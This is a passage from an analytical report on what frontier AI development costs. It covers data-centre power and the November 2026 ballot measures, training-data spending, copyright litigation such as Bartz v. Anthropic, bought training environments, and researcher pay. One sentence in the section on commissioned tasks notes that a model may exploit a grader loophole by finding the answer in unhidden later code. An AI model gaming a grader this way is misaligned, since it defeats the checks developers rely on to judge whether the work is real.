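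Horinger is only one site, and Cottier and Bye think two others in China may match or slightly exceed it. ChinaTalk reports that many Chinese data centres stand idle both because they lack advanced chips and because demand has yet to arrive. Still, the shortage of chips explains Horinger's position better than any shortage of power does. The comparison can't show how much faster American companies would build with China's electricity supply.

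Chinese developers are still planning larger sites. *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, in The Next Web, relays a Bloomberg report of a planned site of roughly one gigawatt that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the report. The site would need about 660,000 chips if it had as many per megawatt as Horinger, though newer chips would reduce that number.

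### The November 2026 votes and the dispute in Congress

In the United States, public opposition has become another reason a site may not get power. On November 3, 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election site Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

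| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or other permission to build | 6 | Defeated |

Nine of these 40 votes were non-binding, and the others apply only to particular towns, counties or sites. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is already disputed, so the results are a poor guide to national opinion. Developers can still build elsewhere, but each refusal removes a possible site and may waste the work already done there. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters' concerns included energy bills, land use and the economic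 effects of AI.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes several proposals that could return in the new session. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt construction of new AI data centres. The GRID Savings Act would make sites that need at least 150 megawatts cover the grid costs they cause. The bipartisan GRID Act would stop new sites of 20 megawatts or more from connecting to the grid.

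Congress has struggled to pass even milder rules. News From The States reported in September that the House had voted overwhelmingly to make state regulators consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity (*Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). Later that month Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican bill with a similar aim (Sivak and Merino, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, 2026). Their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless". After the election, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House energy committee, still firmly opposed a pause on construction (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026).

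A national ban on data center development looks unlikely for now. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) examined the public positions of 393 winning candidates for Congress and found that 62% supported regulation or conditions on development, while 16% supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. State restrictions are more likely, since 35% of the 34 winning candidates for governor it examined supported a ban or moratorium.

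Allsup (2026) reports in *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* that new leaders in the region served by PJM, a grid operator whose territory stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, will help write rules on curtailment. Curtailment means cutting a customer's power use when the grid is short of power. A one-gigawatt site that had to shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about $89 million worth of equipment use. An owner would gladly accept this loss to be connected a year earlier.

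Frontier developers can afford most rules that only make power more expensive, since doubling the price of electricity adds only 7% to the cost of a site. Bans and moratoriums are more serious because they delay construction. They could also affect much smaller companies. The 25,000 accelerators of the hypothetical developer in the first section would need about 61 megawatts if they were Blackwell chips, which is well below the threshold in the GRID Savings Act but three times the one in the GRID Act. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that uses more than 20 megawatts, so the company would have to win a local vote before building there. It could avoid the vote by renting space in a data centre that already has power, though a freeze on new connections would presumably raise the rent.

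## Training data that is collected, bought or made to order

A developer with chips and enough power also needs training data. No frontier developer is known to publish a full data budget. The evidence on data spending comes from lawsuits, press reports and interviews with people who buy or sell data, and it is less complete than the evidence on chips.

Training data is easiest to sort by who gets paid for it.

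| Kind of data | Who gets the money | Unit of cost | Does the cost return with each model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collected from the web | Nobody who wrote it | Computing and staff time per trillion tokens | Mostly no, apart from new pages and better filters |
| Licensed archives | Publishers and websites | A fee per archive and year, or per book | Yes, if the licence runs out |
| Work made to order | Contractors, experts and the companies that manage them | An hour, a rating, a task or a training environment | Largely, because models outgrow old tasks |
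| Data written by models | Whoever owns the chips or sells access to the model | A token | Often, because newer models write better data |

### Text from the web

Most pre-training text is copied from the public web. A developer can run its own crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, or download the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web for years. Software then removes menus and advertisements, sorts the pages by language and discards spam and error messages. To filter the pages further, developers train a small model to score each one, for example on how useful it would be to a student, and keep those with the highest scores.

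The same text often appears at many web addresses, so developers also remove duplicates. To find exact copies, a program calculates a short code from each page and compares the codes. Near copies are harder to find, so the program breaks each page into overlapping runs of words and looks for pages that share most of them. A billion pages form about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs, far too many to compare, so the program first reduces each page to a compact signature that similar pages are likely to share. It then compares only the pages whose signatures match.

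Filtering can remove most of what a crawler finds. FineWeb, an open dataset that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, has 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. A version limited to educational pages has 1.3 trillion.

The computing for this kind of filtering is cheap. Scoring 15 trillion tokens with a 100-million-parameter model takes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. At 20% utilization, that is about 4,200 hours on an H100, or $8,400 at $2 an hour. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same job would cost about $670,000. Developers spend more on choosing a filter, because they have to train a model to test each candidate.

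In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) describe web text as nearly free to the developer and say they know of no payment to the people who wrote it. A newcomer can download FineWeb or the Olmo 3 data and skip much of the work. It can also reduce its copyright risk by using collections of public-domain and openly licensed text, which contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words.

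However, a growing number of websites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI companies routinely ignore these requests. A newcomer that honors the requests would collect less than an older company that copied the same sites years ago.

### How long the public text will last

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text people have made public. The paper's 2024 revision estimated this stock at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It forecast that developers would be training on the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes a model cheaper to serve.

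A simple calculation gives similar dates. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Kandpal and Raffel report that training sets were doubling every eight months. At that rate, training sets would reach a stock of 300 trillion tokens after 4.3 doublings, or 35 months, in November 2027. With a stock of 100 trillion tokens the date is October 2026, and with 1,000 trillion it is early 2029.

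The forecast period has begun. Frontier companies now rarely disclose the size of their training sets, and outsiders can't tell whether any has reached the limit. Training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, so a shortage of text has not stopped progress. Developers have put more of their computing into reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues had named synthetic data as one way past the limit, along with learning from other kinds of data and learning more from each token.

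Developers can also reuse text. Kandpal and Raffel cite a 2023 experiment in which repeating the same data four times reduced model quality only slightly, so 20 trillion good tokens could supply a training run of 80 trillion. Today's shortage is probably of difficult, reliable text and of tasks that still challenge the best models.

### The $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books

Books are attractive for training because they are long, edited and varied. Anthropic downloaded millions of them from pirate websites. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued the company in 2024, and the following summer Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had been wrong to acquire the pirated copies.

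Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, or about $3,100 per book before costs. Authors and publishers have claimed about 91% of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that $1.378 billion remains after $122 million for lawyers, administration and other costs, or $3,127 for each of the 440,490 claimed works.

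The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, said that the first payments would go out in the week of November 23 and cover about 70% of each award. The rest follows once Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that Anthropic must also destroy the pirated libraries within 30 days of the final judgment. The agreement settles only past claims, so Anthropic gets no licence for future books, and authors can still sue over what Claude writes.

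The $3,000 is therefore closer to the price of avoiding a trial than to the price of a book as training data. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), though they rarely award the maximum when there are many works. For 482,000 books, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion.

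Alsup also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, scanning them and training on the scans. Assuming it costs $20 to buy and scan a book, the 482,000 books would have cost about $10 million. Anthropic paid roughly 150 times that for pirating them.

Anthropic could afford the settlement. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the settlement equalled about eight days of revenue. It was also 1.7 times the full development budget of the hypothetical model in the first section, and a start-up that made the same mistake would probably not survive.

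### What the courts have decided so far

Whether developers must pay for text depends largely on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider whether the new use is "transformative", meaning it does something different from the original, and whether it harms the original's market.

In June 2025, two federal courts ruled for developers on training, in the Anthropic case and in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both rulings were limited to the evidence in those cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Meta won partly because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm. The judge thought other authors might win by arguing market dilution, the idea that large numbers of AI-written books could depress sales of human ones.

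In the first ruling from an appeals court, on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a decision for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a search engine on thousands of summaries from the Westlaw legal database. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection matters more for short statements of law than for novels or newspaper articles.

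The decision may not extend to chatbots, because Ross's product found existing court opinions without writing anything new. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case". They also stressed that it did not concern generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports, but lawyers expect others to try the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

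Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, reversed much of his own 2023 ruling in the Ross case. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, notes that the judge counted harm to Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data. That reasoning could be expensive for developers if other courts adopt it. It is somewhat circular, since the market for permission to train exists only if developers need permission, but each licence a developer signs makes it easier for a publisher to prove that such a market exists.

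The largest undecided case is the lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. By November 2026, the publishers were claiming rights in 10.8 million works and waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The US government has sided with the developers on fair use (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

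At the minimum of $750 per work, 10.8 million works would cost $8.1 billion, and at Anthropic's settlement rate of about $3,100, they would cost $33 billion. The actual sum could be much lower if the court groups articles together or excludes many of them, and zero if OpenAI wins. Investors still have to take a risk of this size seriously, and a company with OpenAI's access to money can bear it more easily than a newcomer.

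### Whether licences keep newcomers out

Some developers have paid for data without waiting for the courts to rule. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements from 2023 and 2024 with The Atlantic, Vox Media, the academic publisher Wiley, Reddit and the image library Shutterstock, among others. The parties usually keep the price secret, but The Wall Street Journal has put OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's 2025 agreement with The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year.

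These sums pay for training data and also let OpenAI and Amazon show their users current articles, which a model trained last year can't supply from memory. Outsiders can't tell how much of the price is for each use. Publishers may soon be able to charge more. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, report that newly unsealed material in the New York Times case could strengthen publishers' position in negotiations.

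The argument for payment is that developers now get an expensive input for free while their products compete with the people who made it, so licences would only make them pay for what they already use. A concern is that only rich developers could afford to pay, which Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge even though they favour payment.

How heavily data payments burden newcomers depends largely on how developers pay. Suppose ten archives each charge $25 million a year, or $250 million in total. Anthropic's computing bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the fees would equal about 0.6% of a year's computing at that pace. For a newcomer with the invented model's budget of $900 million, they would equal 28%. A royalty on sales would instead fall more heavily on the established developer. At 2% of revenue, Anthropic would owe about $1.3 billion a year at its third-quarter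 pace, while a newcomer without customers would owe nothing. Kandpal and Raffel suggest revenue sharing of this kind partly because it would spare small developers a large upfront payment.

A rights holder can also refuse to sell. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* summarises Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross obtained the Westlaw material through another company after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Ross wanted to sell a cheaper competitor to Westlaw, so Thomson Reuters had little reason to license the material to it. Ross closed in 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

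For general-purpose models, licences still look like a fairly small barrier. The Olmo team trained a capable model on data it could release publicly, and a publisher that wants income has no reason to turn down a start-up that can pay. That would change if the courts decided that developers need permission for every page. Finding and paying the rights holders for billions of web pages would be impractical for any developer, though a large company would have more lawyers to work on it.

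### What the text would cost if somebody had to write it

Kandpal and Raffel approach the value of text from another direction. They ask what a developer would have to pay people to write a training set of the same size from scratch, and compare the answer with the cost of training for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute, which leaves no time for thought or research, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. The cost is then

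words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85 ≈ $2.14 per thousand words

At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150. If each token counts as a word, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would cost about $32 billion, some 5,700 times the $5.6 million for its final training run. Kandpal and Raffel put this ratio at about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3 and 300 for GPT-4, and describe the usual range as 10 to 1,000.

The estimate is deliberately low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. Counting each token as a word raises the estimate, because a token is often only part of a word. At three-quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek's text would cost $24 billion, and the conclusion holds with either correction.

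No developer pays this sum or would agree to, because people wrote the text for their own reasons, many of them had already earned money from it, and copying it for a model doesn't use it up. A developer that had to pay by the word would order far less text and choose it more carefully. Producing the full amount would take about 4.1 million people working 2,000 hours each for a year, so even a company with $32 billion to spare couldn't buy it quickly.

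Kandpal and Raffel also discuss the objection that a model learns from text much as a person does. An engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language and later gets a raise does not owe the blogger a share. The comparison is weaker for a company that copies billions of posts to build a competing product, but it explains why the amount an author is owed can be very different from the cost of the labour that went into the text.

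The calculation is therefore best read as an argument about fairness, and it provides little information about what developers spend. It does show how much a newcomer gains from free text. The estimated cost of writing the training set exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies compared, and exceeded total annual revenue for three.

### Tasks and environments made to order

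Market prices for commissioned data are unrelated to $2.14 per thousand words. Developers have long paid people to write model answers and rate pairs of responses. Kandpal and Raffel cite 2023 rates of about $1 to $50 an hour for this kind of work. Developers have since wanted harder material. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the data company Mercor describes a move from low-skilled crowd work to teams of engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who write tests and training environments.

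Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, gathered prices from 18 people at companies that build or buy training environments. A typical task costs $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. The tasks often run inside an imitation of a real program, such as a spreadsheet or a travel website, where the model can click and type without doing any damage. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for its ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million.

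Some of the tasks that a developer buys are unusable. Some have graders with loopholes. In a programming task, for example, the model may find the answer in a later version of the code that the builder forgot to hide. Other tasks are too easy or too hard, and the model learns nothing from comparing its attempts at a task if they all pass or all fail.

Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

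1 − (1 − p)<sup>64</sup>

which gives 73% for a pass rate of 2% and 86% for 3%. At the other end, one person suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Better models reach that point on more of the old tasks, so developers have to keep buying new ones. The imitation programs last longer, since one of them can hold hundreds of different tasks.

Testing and waste can make a usable task much more expensive than the quoted price. Suppose a developer buys a $300,000 environment, orders 500 tasks for it at either $200 or $1,000 each, and tries every task 64 times. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the cost of 64 attempts at $480, assuming 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. The example uses invented shares of usable tasks, 20% for the $200 tasks and 65% for the $1,000 tasks.

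| | Tasks at $200 | Tasks at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 500 tasks | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Testing | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | $640,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Usable tasks | 100 | 325 |
| Cost per usable task | $6,400 | $3,200 |

The cheap tasks would be the better purchase only if more than 40% of them were usable. A second batch of the $1,000 tasks would cost about $2,280 per usable task, because it would use the environment the developer already has.

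Mechanize argues that buying cheap tasks costs developers more in the end. It expects a developer to use each task about five times in research and training, at a total computing cost of $2,400, which is wasted if the task is bad. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The token price it assumes is also probably well above a large developer's own costs. At $1.50 per million tokens, the five uses would cost $240, and developers would have less reason to pay for quality.

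In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, the largest sum reported. Barber and Denain do not know what Anthropic actually spent. At $3,200 each, $1 billion would buy about 310,000 usable tasks. It would also equal a quarter of Anthropic's estimated research compute spending for 2025, so commissioned data may no longer be a minor expense. Compute still costs much more. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026.

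Even a developer with plenty of money can't immediately buy as many good tasks as it wants. Sellers told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Contractors may have a chatbot write the tasks, for instance, and someone has to catch this. One founder's company could have earned more if it could have produced tasks faster at the same quality. A newcomer would have to compete with the largest AI companies for these sellers' time. Some of those companies also build tasks themselves to keep their plans secret.

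Sellers offer some tasks to several developers at once. Two founders said that an exclusive sale costs four or five times as much as a shared one. A newcomer that accepts shared tasks could therefore pay $2 million to $2.5 million for tasks that would cost $10 million if bought exclusively. It would gain no lead over competitors, but it could catch up on skills they already have. One founder said that companies behind the frontier also tend to train on worked solutions more than they use reinforcement learning. Training on worked solutions takes one good solution per task and doesn't require a large reinforcement-learning system.

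### Data that models write

Models can produce examples for a tiny fraction of what a contractor charges. In *LLM2LLM* (2024), a larger model wrote new examples based on those a smaller model had got wrong, and the smaller model then trained on the new examples. Writing them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost at most $3.64 per dataset, and no more than a few cents for simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

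Those datasets were small, but at the scale of pre-training, generating synthetic data can take more computing than the training itself. Checking the data also costs money. A program can test whether generated code runs, but there is no comparably cheap way to check whether a generated legal argument is sound. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many imitation websites are useless because their builders used AI carelessly to write them and left them full of bugs.

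Training environments also produce synthetic data. When a model solves a task, the developer can save the solution and use it as a worked example for another model. An expensive task can therefore be useful twice, and a company with a strong model gets more from such tasks because its model solves more of them. Developers can regenerate synthetic data with each better model, so the cost often recurs, but as part of research compute.

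### What users supply

People who use a model show its developer which tasks matter and where the model fails. For example, a programmer who rejects a suggestion and types something else supplies a problem and a better answer. Contractors can produce similar data, but they aren't working on a project of their own and have no reason to care whether the code keeps working.

This much data would also be hard to buy. If a coding tool has a million daily users who each accept or reject 20 suggestions, it collects 20 million judgments a day. Paying contractors $20 an hour to spend one minute on each would cost about $6.7 million a day, or $2.4 billion a year. The tool's owner gets them from paying users. Many of these judgments are of little use for training, because users accept bad suggestions and rarely explain why they reject one. Some business customers also forbid training on their data.

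Some evidence suggests that developers value this material. Barber and Denain name the coding company Cursor as one that can build training tasks from its users' data. A researcher told them that people who design tasks need to know how customers really use the tools. AI companies also work with businesses that understand a particular kind of user. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with the shopping platform Shopify. These partnerships may include help with training tasks, though the terms are not public.

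None of this measures how much user data improves a model. The best test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with user data and one without, but no frontier developer appears to have published such a comparison. There is some reason to doubt that a newcomer needs the data, because DeepSeek-V3 came close to the leading models of late 2024 before DeepSeek's chat app became widely popular, although DeepSeek could learn from what others had already done. Newcomers can also download conversations that people agreed to share, such as WildChat's million exchanges with ChatGPT, but these are getting older and anyone else can use them too.

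User data probably matters more for improving existing products than for reaching the frontier. A newcomer without its own model can also start collecting it by building a product on another company's model. Cursor began this way and later trained its own models. This approach takes years and requires a product that people want, and the model's supplier can raise its prices or launch a competing product in the meantime.

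## Researchers and engineers as a cost

According to press reports, a few AI researchers have pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet staff accounted for only 15% of MiniMax's spending in 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's, while older estimates for individual frontier models ranged from 29% to 49%. These percentages use different definitions of staff cost and total cost, so they are weak evidence of a trend unless they are recalculated with the same definitions.

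### What counts as pay

Lessin's *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It* describes the usual pay arrangement at Silicon Valley start-ups. Employees get a cash salary plus stock that vests, meaning they receive it in instalments if they stay. Early employees mostly get options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, and later ones get promises of shares.

A company normally expenses this stock over the vesting period, at its value on the day of the grant. If the shares then rise, the employee gains but the recorded expense stays the same. OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion in 2025 was more than ten times its valuation in early 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Each share rose by less, because new investors received new shares, but stock worth $1 million in early 2023 could still have been worth several million two years later.

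Some private companies promise employees shares that vest only when the company goes public or is acquired. Accounting rules postpone the expense until that happens, so a single quarter's accounts can include several years of share-based pay.

The cost of one model also depends on how much of each person's time it took. Suppose the 300 staff behind the hypothetical model in the first section each get $400,000 a year in salary and $2.4 million of stock over four years. With the stock valued at the time of the grant, that comes to the $1 million a year assumed there. If the stock has since risen fivefold, a year's instalment is worth $3 million and each person's annual pay is $3.4 million. Compute and data cost $600 million, as before. The table gives the staff cost and, in brackets, its share of the whole development cost.

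| What counts as pay | Half of working time charged to the model | All working time charged |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $60 million (9%) | $120 million (17%) |
| Salary and stock at grant value | $150 million (20%) | $300 million (33%) |
| Salary and stock at its later value | $510 million (46%) | $1,020 million (63%) |

The highest count of what the same staff cost for the same work is 17 times the lowest. Grant value is the most sensible measure of development cost because it is what the company agreed to pay. Salary alone is more useful for estimating how long a start-up's cash will last.

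The later value matters most to a competitor. In the example, an employee with three years of stock still to vest would give up $9 million by leaving, and a company hiring that person would have to replace at least part of it. A rising valuation therefore makes staff harder to poach until their stock vests. After that, it may make them more likely to leave, because they are rich enough to start a company. In June 2026, when Anthropic's most recent valuation was $965 billion, Nolan (2026) wrote that a listing could make hundreds of its employees millionaires.

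### Staff shares in company accounts

Epoch AI took the staff costs of MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents and compared them with all operating expenses, including stock pay. Those expenses also include the cost of serving customers and other costs, which together came to $124 million at MiniMax and $57 million at Z.ai. The older range of 29% to 49%, from Cottier and colleagues, covers only the development of a single model. A fairer comparison would measure staff costs as a share of combined spending on staff and research compute.

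| Company and period | Staff | Share of all operating expenses | Research compute | Share of staff and research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | 15% | $142 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | 23% | $183 million | 28% |

This change closes 10 of the 14 percentage points between MiniMax and the bottom of the older range, and 5 of the 6 points for Z.ai, so most of the apparent fall in staff costs comes from using a different denominator.

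The remaining gap is no easier to interpret. The older estimates count only researchers and engineers, whereas the company figures presumably include sales and office staff, so the share for developers alone would be lower than 25% or 28%. The older estimates also allowed too little for experiments. If a final run costs $100 million, all compute for the model costs $200 million and staff cost $133 million, staff account for 40% of the total. If compute really costs eight times as much as the final run, the same staff account for only 14%. That correction goes too far if some of the extra compute was for other models, because the people who worked on those models would have to be counted too.

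Figures for two Chinese companies in 2025 are also hard to compare with figures for four models that American companies developed by 2023, when pay and chip prices were different. Staff have plausibly become a smaller part of the cost at the frontier, where compute budgets have multiplied, but these percentages can't establish that.

Anthropic's accounts give only an upper limit on the cost of researchers and engineers, because the published breakdowns separate compute from everything else. Almazora reports that Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The 2026 figures below are calculated from the revenue, operating losses and compute costs in the company's later filings.

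| Period | Operating expenses | Compute and infrastructure | Everything else | Share of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $12.65 billion | $7.33 billion | $5.3 billion | 42% |
| First half of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $8.9 billion | $8.0 billion | 47% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $7.5 billion | 43% |

"Everything else" includes marketing, offices and legal costs as well as staff. It may also include fees to cloud companies. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which charge for the service.

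Parekh reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026 and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion. Stock pay may explain much of the $2.3 billion difference, which equals about 14% of operating expenses, because companies usually leave stock pay out of adjusted results. Other charges could also contribute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a Class E stock for employees, which carries votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so it is not a form of pay.

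### Headcount and the hiring contest

The leading developers have grown from small start-ups to companies with thousands of employees. Epoch AI's data on headcounts up to 2025 implied that OpenAI's staff was growing about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold.

Anthropic's more recent headcount has to be estimated from its revenue. Fried gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee, calculated from twelve months of revenue and the latest reported headcount. That implies about 5,300 employees if the twelve months ended in September 2026, with revenue of about $35 billion, or about 3,000 employees if they ended in June. In May, Epoch AI put revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Its figure for Anthropic is probably higher than Fried's because Epoch AI annualized the latest revenue, which gives a far larger number than the past year's total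 when sales are growing this fast.

At an average of $1 million per person, a staff of 3,000 to 5,300 would cost $3 billion to $5.3 billion a year. That is 8% to 13% of Anthropic's compute bill, which was about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's other expenses that quarter were $7.5 billion. If all of that were pay, the average employee would have cost $5.7 million to $10 million a year, so much of it must have gone on other things or on unusually large stock charges.

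The most public contest for researchers began in mid-2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that offers of that size were for a few senior positions and were not simply signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that summer that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million over four years. Meta also invested about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, came to lead its AI work, though that sum can't be counted as his pay.

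None of the reported individual packages comes from a published contract. Altman had a reason to make a competitor's offers sound excessive, and a headline total may include stock that vests only if the employee stays or meets targets. A package of $250 million over four years is still small beside a compute budget. It comes to $62.5 million a year, which would rent about 3,600 H100s around the clock at $2 per GPU-hour.

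In 2026 some of the largest gains came from stock that employees already held. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in the spring to nearly $1.5 trillion at its November listing, so a grant made in between could have risen in value by up to half in the new hire's first year. A company whose valuation is flat would have to offer a larger grant or more cash to compete.

### Why a few people can ask for so much

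A researcher's value to a company depends on how much computing the research affects. OpenAI was expected to spend roughly $19 billion on research compute in 2026, so an improvement that saved 1% of it would be worth $190 million. At MiniMax, which spent $142 million in the first nine months of 2025, the same improvement would have saved $1.4 million. OpenAI could pay $20 million for someone likely to find it and expect to save far more than that, while MiniMax would lose money on the same offer. Large compute budgets therefore raise pay for the best researchers, even at companies that could never use their ideas on that scale.

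Mistakes also cost more on large runs. If an experienced engineer can reduce the chance of wasting a $500 million run from 20% to 10%, that engineer saves $50 million on average. An employer can't easily tell in advance who has this ability, so it will pay a premium for people who have already helped to complete a large run. Few people have this experience, because few organisations have had enough chips for such a run. Universities teach the mathematics of training, but students can't practise there on 100,000 accelerators.

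Such people also know things that never appear in papers. A paper usually describes the method that worked, but not the many that failed or the early signs that a training run was about to go wrong. Someone who remembers which ideas failed at full scale can save a new employer several $50 million test runs. A 2026 Epoch AI experiment offers at best weak evidence that reading about a method is not enough to make it work. AI models had to develop a training technique, and some could not match the results of the competing human method even though they apparently already had information about it. That may reflect the models' own weaknesses more than anything missing from the paper.

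The industry's history suggests that unwritten knowledge doesn't stay in one company for long. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. People from several established laboratories founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it had trained the largest known model. California, where many of these companies are based, generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. Knowledge also spreads through publication, and DeepSeek and the Olmo team have both published detailed descriptions of their methods.

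If knowledge moves with people, hiring the right person is a quick way to get it, and researchers' pay reflects that. But the advantage is temporary, because other companies can hire in the same way, and a method that hundreds of people understand gives little advantage. High pay should last only where new problems keep appearing, as they do each time developers train on a larger scale. Some of the money may also be for reputation, because a famous researcher attracts investors and other researchers. Companies don't publish how much a particular hire improved their models, so it is hard to say more than this.

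For a newcomer, experienced people are more expensive than scarce, in the sense that a higher offer can move someone from one company to another within weeks, while a higher offer for power may only buy a place in the queue. A developer could hire ten such people at $20 million a year and 290 others at $500,000 for $345 million, not much more than the $300 million assumed for the invented model. Money may not be enough, however, because a researcher who wants to work on the largest models will hesitate to join a company with 25,000 accelerators, whatever the salary.

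### Whether AI lowers the cost

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. In 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to it. This doesn't reduce the need for engineers by the same proportion, because they also plan experiments, read results and decide what to try next. The overall gain is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ f)

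where s is the share of working time spent on a task and f is how many times faster AI makes it. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets through work 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed.

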